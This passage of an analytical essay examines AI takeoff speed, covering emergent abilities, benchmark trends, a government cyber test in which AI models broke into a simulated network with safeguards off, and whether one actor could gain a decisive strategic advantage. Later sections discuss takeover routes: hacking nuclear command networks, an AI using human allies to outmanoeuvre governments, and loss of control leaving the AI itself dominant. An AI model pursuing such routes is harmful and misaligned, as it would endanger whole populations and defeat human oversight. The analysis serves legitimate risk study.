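In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of scenario that Yudkowsky imagines. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how confident anyone should be.

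### Choosing what to compare AI with

A base rate is only as good as its reference class, the group of past cases used for comparison. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, calls the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, world output, chess programs and inventions such as computers and ships. But AI Impacts found one of its ten large jumps in ships, so a comparison that seems to favour one side can contain evidence for the other.

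Christiano's point about competition has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as a field, and somebody who already knows the outcome can choose the definition that fits it. Few people were trying to build powered aeroplanes in 1903, which would make a jump unsurprising, but many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

Another objection is that historians can make almost anything look smooth by choosing the right measure. One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether the growth of large ships was "continuous" from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipbuilders might have seen steady improvement, but the Aztecs saw ships unlike any they knew. The point is fair, but it concerns effects on people who hadn't followed the technology's development, which a survey of technical trends isn't meant to measure.

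Past cases do rule out some extreme positions. Someone who says technology never jumps has to explain nuclear weapons, and someone who says that important inventions usually jump has to explain penicillin and the steam engine's long improvement. They also show how much evidence a particular claim needs. Suppose the base rate is 10 percent, so the odds are 1 to 9 in favour of a jump. New evidence changes the odds like this:

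new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there will be a jump ÷ its chance if there won't)

If the probability of a jump starts at 10 percent, evidence that is three times as likely when a jump is coming as when one isn't raises it to 25 percent. The evidence would have to be nine times as likely to raise it to 50 percent.

For some technologies, such evidence quickly makes the base rate irrelevant. In 1937, the thousand-year history of explosives gave almost no reason to expect one thousands of times more powerful. Two years later, physicists knew that a splitting uranium atom released tens of millions of times more energy than an atom in a chemical explosion, which was far better evidence than any survey of past jumps in ships and bridges. There is no equally strong evidence for or against a sudden jump in AI. The closest is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and people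 still disagree about what it shows.

Some causes of the ten events fit AI better than others. AI has no obvious counterpart to a new source of energy, and people have hardly neglected it. A threshold like the one for crossing the Atlantic is easier to imagine. A company can't give a year-long project to a system that loses track of the work after a week, however quick or knowledgeable it is. Systems could therefore get faster and more knowledgeable for years with little effect on such projects, then suddenly become useful for them once they were reliable enough. People who measured reliability would see this coming, much as someone tracking rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted the missile.

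## Jumps and smooth trends in measured AI performance

Whether anyone would foresee a threshold in AI depends on what they measure. The same models can seem to improve suddenly or gradually depending on how testers score them, and researchers have argued about this since 2022.

### Abilities that appear with scale

That year Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, one of their examples, GPT-3 models got very few sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy climbed steeply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models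 trained with thirty to fifty times as much compute did far better.

If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, a company could test one model, find nothing worrying, and then be surprised by dangerous abilities in the next.

Part of the suddenness came from the gaps between models. Google's PaLM, for instance, came in three sizes, each eight or nine times as large as the last. An ability that improved gradually over that range would appear to jump on a chart with only three points. Wei and colleagues also noticed that on some tasks the loss improved while accuracy stayed near zero or at chance, so the small models were getting better in a way that accuracy didn't measure.

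### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo blamed the scoring. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake anywhere ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of completing the task = p^50

| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Longest task with even odds |
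|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

In a task with 50 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent lifts success on the whole task from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly when measured by finished tasks, even though the average number of correct steps rises only from 45 to 49.5.

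Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers in two ways. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, performance rose sharply with model size. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same outputs gave a smooth curve. They also used larger sets of test questions and found that the small models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

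This is strong evidence that many emergent abilities were predictable in principle, but much weaker evidence that they weren't sudden in practice, because users often want the whole task done. A tax return with one wrong box out of 50 is still wrong. The 50-step task is an example of an ordinary threshold effect.

How quickly success rises over time depends on how much more compute the improvement takes and how fast compute grows. Suppose it takes a thousand times more compute to cut the error per step from 10 percent to 1 percent. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, success takes about five years to rise from 0.5 to 60 percent.

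### Grokking

A sudden change can also occur within a single training run. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on tables of clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero after reaching a limit, and held back part of each table as a test. In one run, a network had memorised nearly all its training examples within a thousand steps but failed on the held-back ones. It took close to a million steps to learn the general rule and get those right too.

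In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues examined the inner workings of such a network, trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the sum wraps round automatically because a full turn ends where it began.

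Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how far it had developed in copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorised. Over the next 8,000, the angle-based method gradually took shape, while performance on the held-back sums hardly improved. In a clean-up phase of about 4,600 passes, the training rule's penalty on large parameters then caused the memorised answers to fade, and the network suddenly did well on sums it had never seen.

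That is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to get advance warning of jumps. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for because they had already worked out the method the trained network used. Nobody can yet do this for an ability that no model has. Grokking also depends on training on a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

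### Thresholds that survive better scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested whether emergence disappears under fairer scoring. They compared models by training loss instead of size. On MMLU and on school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The pattern remained when they used a score that gives partial credit for putting more probability on the right answer.

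Some tasks do seem to have a real threshold, but performance beyond it rose steadily as the loss fell, without a sudden jump.

Chance can affect whether a network masters a task. A network starts with random parameters, set by a number called a seed, and developers normally train a large model only once. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many small networks that differed only in their seeds, on tasks such as counting in sequences longer than any in the training data. The results often fell into two clusters: some networks mastered the task and others failed badly. As the networks got larger, the share in each cluster changed gradually.

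Suppose the chance of mastering a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size may well see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill appears at the fourth size. Averaged over many random seeds, the success rate rises steadily. That wouldn't reassure me much as a developer, because a company releases a particular model, not an average. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, could differ greatly in what they can do.

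Some of these thresholds can be predicted shortly before models reach them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task lets the ability appear at a lower level of general skill. By tracking how the threshold moved as they added training examples, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability without the extra training. At recent growth rates, compute increases fourfold in about a year.

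### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Some safety plans depend on such warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI. One of its background assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually.

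The assumption of approximate continuity relates capabilities to inputs and does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research could start a runaway feedback loop. If research effort then grew a hundredfold in a month and capabilities grew with it, the assumption would still hold, although people outside the company would see an enormous leap.

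Under this assumption, DeepMind's researchers can test a safety method on today's models and fix what goes wrong before the next ones arrive. They need to plan only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. If AI went in one step from present chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. They consider a jump of that size unlikely because AI progress hasn't looked that discontinuous so far.

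A threshold effect in one skill doesn't violate this assumption, which covers only large jumps in general capability. The plan deals with dangerous skills separately. Developers decide what test score would indicate that a model is dangerous, forecast when models will reach it and prepare their defences by then. This works if the score rises visibly before it reaches the danger level. On the 50-step task, somebody who records only complete successes sees a success rate of 0.5 percent and has almost nothing to extrapolate from. Recording the number of correct steps would give much better warning.

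### The Zero Energy test

This matters most at present for hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports a result that looks a lot like a jump. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, it had no planted way in. Three OpenAI models tried to break into it without human help.

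| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

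Some conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding to attacks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. This was roughly the access an attacker with an existing foothold would have, though the models had no login details. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most real ones, which left them fewer ways in. The institute considers the result a minimum for what the models can do, since more time or better prompting might get more out of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have succeeded with a larger budget.

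Small samples can exaggerate a jump from no successes to all successes. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding eleven times in a row, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. If the break-in were a chain of 50 equally hard steps, raising the overall success rate from 10 to 80 percent would require raising the success rate per step from 95.5 to 99.6 percent. That tenfold cut in errors would still be a very large improvement for one generation of models.

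A real break-in isn't a simple chain. The institute was struck that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen before in its simulated networks. A new kind of ability may have appeared with GPT-6 Astra, but the earlier tests are weak evidence that older models lacked it, because those networks had planted routes that a model could follow without doing research.

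*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, compares the same two generations on tests with finer scoring. The success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 17 to 39 percent on a set of hard challenges, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group, and from 85 to 100 percent on narrow exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. Skill at evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent, but Zero Energy had no defenders to evade. The other gains are large, and they could be enough to take models from never breaching a network to breaching it every time.

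The AI Security Institute's earlier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network called The Last Ones, provides a longer record. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. If the steps were equally hard, the success rate per step would have risen from 96.3 to 98.4 percent, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. The institute also measures the average number of steps each model completes. This average kept rising as testers let models process more text, up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). By the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly completing the whole attack.

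So the model that failed Zero Energy every time was already close to the top of the easier test. The institute can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is, and it was a new test for all three models, so there is no past trend from which to calculate a discontinuity in years. The AI Security Institute has called recent gains in hacking "jumps", in the everyday sense of the word. I think the evidence fits a threshold effect on top of very fast improvement better than a break in the underlying skill. This distinction may be little comfort to a company defending its network, because the best models went from first beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one in about seven months.

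Biology tests on Anthropic's newest model show the opposite pattern, with scores rising but passing no threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated how long people would have needed to reproduce the participants' work without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes estimates of 8.4 working days for work done with an earlier model and 15 for work done with Claude Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls this a modest improvement but expects a later model to bring a step change, once somebody finds a way around the faults that make the plans unworkable. He isn't convinced that such tests would catch it beforehand.

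### Sizing the latest record

To see whether AI in general has jumped, one needs a measure that covers many skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It treats each model as having some level of ability and each benchmark as having some difficulty, and fits both to the results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

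The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so if ability rises in equal steps, a benchmark score might go 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 58, 73, 85 and 92 percent. Progress looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A single benchmark is therefore a poor place to look for a jump in ability, and a combined index is better.

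In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Even if all five points had arrived overnight, they would be worth:

5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years

That is a little over four months of progress, some of which the trend already predicted. If two months separated the two records, for example, the trend accounts for 2.3 points and the excess shrinks to about ten weeks. AI Impacts would call a discontinuity substantial only if the index rose about 140 points more than expected. That threshold is high partly because AI was already improving quickly, and on a steep trend any given gain equals fewer years of progress.

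OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached roughly the same level about a week later. If Fable's lead had come from a secret insight of the kind Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind, a competitor would probably not have caught up so soon.

A high index score doesn't mean a model has passed the thresholds that matter to employers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

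The clearest break in the index is an increase in slope. Before 2024 the best score rose by about 8 points a year, by Epoch's estimate, so progress since then has been nearly twice as fast. If the old trend is extended from September 2024 to November 2026, it ends about 13 points below the actual best score, a gap equal to just over a year and a half of progress at the old rate. That gap built up over more than two years and many models.

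### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR also reports a stricter 80 percent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

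The table of 50-step tasks helps explain this growth. Each time the error rate per step halves, the longest task a model can complete half the time roughly doubles. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

It also suggests how the trend could steepen without any new ability appearing. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5 percent of steps and catches 80 percent of its mistakes. That leaves uncaught mistakes on 1 percent of steps, and the model can manage tasks of about 69 steps. If it learns to catch 98 percent, it can manage about 690, so a moderate improvement in checking its own work makes its horizon ten times longer.

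The horizon has grown faster than the old trend. METR put GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at about 25 minutes in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best models reached three hours in April 2026. That growth over eight months implies a doubling time of less than three months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, but it agrees with Epoch AI's finding of acceleration on three of its four measures of capability.

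Noise limits what anyone can conclude from a single model's result. In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, which is more than two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace, so a jump equal to about a year of progress could go undetected. The range is wide mainly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

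Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Researchers then switch to harder ones, and a break in the trend could be mistaken for a difference between the old test and the new. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities rather than only extend trends. It would use several kinds of evidence and be updated much more often than once a year.

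### Forecasts that were too slow

AI can keep surprising people without progressing in jumps if they consistently expect too little. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic about its progress than most, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

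In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons for his misses, and neither involves a jump. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the Epoch index, he would have expected about 11 points a year when the true rate was 14. After 18 months, his forecast would be 4.5 points too low, almost as large as Fable 5.2's record margin, even if progress had been steady. Second, he hadn't realized that a rise from 2 to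 4 percent on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. The score of 40 percent at the end of 2025 was just at the point on the S-shaped curve where equal gains in ability start to add the most points.

The METR forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Most forecasters expected the 80 percent horizon to rise from 25 minutes in August 2025 to three hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every five or six months. That is somewhat faster than the trend since 2019, which they had roughly extended, but the recent trend was much steeper.

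Forecast errors can help distinguish a jump from a steep trend. A forecast made a week before a jump is nearly as wrong as one made a year before. If the trend is just steeper than people think, errors are small over short periods and grow over longer ones, and people can fix them by correcting the slope. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This suggests a steep trend, though one person's forecasts are weak evidence.

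Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the forecast was about 28 years too late. That error isn't a 28-year discontinuity, because the formula compares a result with a measure's past trend, not with people's expectations. As with the Jacobian conjecture, there was also no score that rose gradually from year to year. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

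Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

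## From a capability threshold to a decisive lead

AI has had little effect on total output so far, and one explanation is that people still do whatever it can't. This is also a general argument against abrupt effects. Suppose an industry depends on a hundred tasks, and AI does five of them at first and 15 later, while people do the rest. Work speeds up as machines take on more of it, but they never take over everything at once. Ngo's remark that people can compensate for an AI system's weaknesses is a short version of this argument.

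The handover can indeed be gradual. But the speed-up may not be, because the remaining tasks become a bottleneck, as experiments would for very fast researchers. By the same arithmetic, if AI does a share f of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 100)

Here f is a share of the hours people used to spend on the whole job. The last column of the table shows what happens if people whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the remaining ones.

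| Share done by AI | Speed-up if people keep to their own tasks | Speed-up if freed people help with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

If people keep to their own tasks and AI takes over another tenth of the work each year, the pace of work rises about ninefold over nine years and then another elevenfold in the tenth. This is a threshold effect without a jump in ability, since AI gained no more ability in the tenth year than in the others.

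When freed workers can help, most of the gain comes earlier, and the last tenth of the work only doubles the pace. But not all work can be split among more people the way bridge inspections can; ten judges, for example, don't reach a verdict ten times faster than one.

Companies can also work around a missing skill. An online bank, for example, doesn't need a machine that can serve customers at a counter. So the last few tasks create a sharp threshold only if the job requires them, people can't share them out, and nothing else causes a delay.

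Sometimes a rule is the last obstacle to a large speedup. Suppose an AI system does an hour of human work in 36 seconds but must then wait ten minutes for a manager's approval. It works less than six times as fast as a person. If the approval rule is dropped, it works a hundred times as fast as a person, although the system itself hasn't changed.

Physical processes and regulation can remove the threshold altogether. If a drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, and AI does all the laboratory work a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years. Automating the last laboratory task may transform the laboratory, but patients would get new drugs at most one and a half times as fast.

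### Institutions and the pace of change

Delays of this kind are central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve.

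Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with two other views. Many AI chief executives and, they note, some of the industry's harshest critics expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what both sides miss. They agree that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold up new medicines, but say that people who point this out should also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance through computer simulation.

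That example also shows how effects could still become abrupt. If AI produced thousands of promising drugs while trials stayed slow, reforming the trials could release many of them at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In fields where mistakes can kill people, they expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its invention.

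Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If open-ended work is the last part of research that AI can't do, it could hold back research as a whole for some time. But this is evidence about what AI can do now, which a better model could change without any reform of institutions.

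Their account is more convincing for hospitals, courts and ordinary companies than for those who don't need anyone's permission. A hacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Society as a whole could therefore adapt slowly while a few actors gain power quickly.

### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. He defines it as a lead in technology and other areas that is "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must also be able to keep that position indefinitely. It also says it is not at all clear that such an advantage will be possible.

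Bostrom's argument is mainly about timing. Competing projects are often months or a few years apart, so the others have time to catch up if takeoff lasts decades, but the leader may complete a takeoff that lasts days before any other project starts its own.

Even without a break in the trend, the same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

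Even a large gain in productivity may not be enough for a small group. *Superintelligence 7*, the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace led (2014), includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. (It would amount to ten trillion dollars, about an eighth of the world economy at the time.) If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

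Another participant objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal what others made or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had grown so rich. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

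To gain control of the world, the leader needs more than speed. It also has to stay ahead of imitators, have some capability that overcomes other countries' defences, and be willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials each proposed route requires and how long someone would need to control the AI. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Some routes might therefore be open to a rogue employee with a few hours' access to the AI, and others only to a state.

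### First movers in farming and industry

History gives some reason to doubt that a lead would last. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the Jane Street debate, Hanson (2011) pointed out that second movers still made big gains in the farming and industrial revolutions. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained only a modest share of the new world that followed. Hanson's explanation is that both revolutions came from better ways to spread innovations. The revolutions raised the pioneers' growth rate rather than immediately increasing the population they could support, and other people could adopt the same methods.

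Chimpanzees had no chance to share in the gains from human culture, because they couldn't copy it or make themselves useful to humans. An AI breakthrough would leave rivals in a more similar position if they couldn't reproduce it, which depends partly on whether it was a single deep insight or a mass of accumulated skills.

The historical comparison also depends on who counts as a first mover. Readers of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested James Watt and the head of the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Watt became rich, but his share of the world was tiny. Hanson gives no figures for anybody's share.

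More seriously, one reader argued that if AI compresses the whole transition into a few years, a delay that hardly mattered in the past could decide the outcome. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so latecomers had plenty of time to adopt it before the early farmers could take over everything. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and four years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

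### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual route

Kokotajlo (2019) tried to turn this into a full argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and asked whether one project could still end up able to take over the world.

He began by giving countries chess-style ratings for their ability to make war. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier, which means odds of about ten to one in its favor. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough to defeat the rest of the world then, a lead of 0.3 to three years should be enough in a world that moves 10 to 100 times faster.

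To show how a project could get that far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that publish some of their discoveries and keep others secret. All of them can use the published discoveries, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if its rivals together discover far more. He thought an AI project could live on investors' money for about five years without selling anything that gave its secrets away. He also noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

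One objection is that the other projects could pool their secrets. If ten projects make discoveries equally quickly and nine share everything, each of the nine gains nine times as many new secrets as the tenth. Kokotajlo answered that AI research spreads largely through a few talented people talking face to face, so sharing it would be harder than organising a trade embargo. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project and could win the advantage itself.

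Kokotajlo later found a worse problem with the essay. According to a note added to it, he never wrote the improved version he had promised because he realised the argument "made a big mistake". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he calls one of the essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" and recommends leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. He still thinks a gradual takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage, but he came to believe that a strong automatic force works against such an advantage when many projects take part.

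Speeding up both projects equally doesn't by itself widen the lead. Suppose the leader has 60 secret discoveries and the second project makes ten a month, so the lead is six months. If both projects become ten times faster, the second makes a hundred a month and needs only 18 days to make those 60. The lead is still 60 discoveries, or six months' progress at the old pace. It would be five years' progress only if the second project still needed six months to catch up. For the lead to grow, the leader has to add to its secrets faster than they leak.

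### Copying, theft and loss of control

Leaks look likely at present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, only the highest of which protects against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. People generally put AI companies at level two or three. A state that steals a model's parameters can close most of the gap at once, provided it has the chips and staff to run and improve the model. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a public one.

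They also question whether one step in capability could be decisive. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's record on the Epoch index, which suggests that the gap between the leading companies' public models is small.

An intelligence explosion could open a much wider gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the AI itself might then hold the decisive advantage, a possibility Kokotajlo also had in mind.

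### Defences and the will to attack

Nuclear weapons are the hardest defence to overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile shield with no gaps. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such approaches, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get past them.

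An attacker would need a near-perfect strike. Destroying 95 percent of 300 warheads leaves 15, enough to destroy several cities. To have a 90 percent chance that none survives, the attacker would need about a 99.965 percent chance of destroying each one, assuming their fates are independent. Luisa Rodriguez summarises a podcast discussion in which her two guests say that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. They consider hacking the most plausible route, because command bunkers may be 700 metres underground but still depend on digital networks. A successful attack on those networks could disable many weapons at once, so the calculation for independent warheads might not apply.

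An AI might also avoid a direct attack. Participants in Grace's discussion argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men defeated two large empires. Critics pointed out that these victories depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. It would then have to outmanoeuvre governments rather than destroy their weapons.

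The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to take over the world. *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes a call for an immediate attack on the Soviet Union, but within a few years the Soviets could retaliate and the opportunity was gone. One commenter there guesses that killing millions of people outside self-defence was politically unacceptable. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on the values of whoever holds it.

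The monopoly might not have been enough anyway. A participant in Grace's discussion noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it. Another participant thought that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

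Rivals may act before the leader does. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a country that feared for its sovereignty might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop another from getting powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues add that even if this fear was mistaken, it could make states quick to attack in a crisis. So belief in a coming threshold could have abrupt effects whether or not the threshold exists.

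### Fast and slow links in one scenario

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, separates the steps in a rapid AI catastrophe into six conditions. Luuk defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" as months to years.

| Condition | Fast if | Slow if |
|---|---|---|
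| A superintelligent system exists | Luuk takes this as the starting point | |
| It already knows enough | Existing knowledge is sufficient | It has to learn more |
| It learns whatever is missing | It can test ideas on a computer | It needs physical experiments |
| It gains control of something dangerous | One weak digital barrier stands in the way | Several people must approve, or somebody needs a physical key |
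| Knowledge and control together let it cause a catastrophe | Luuk treats this as immediate | |
| It, or whoever directs it, uses that ability | The intention is already there | The intention comes later, or never |

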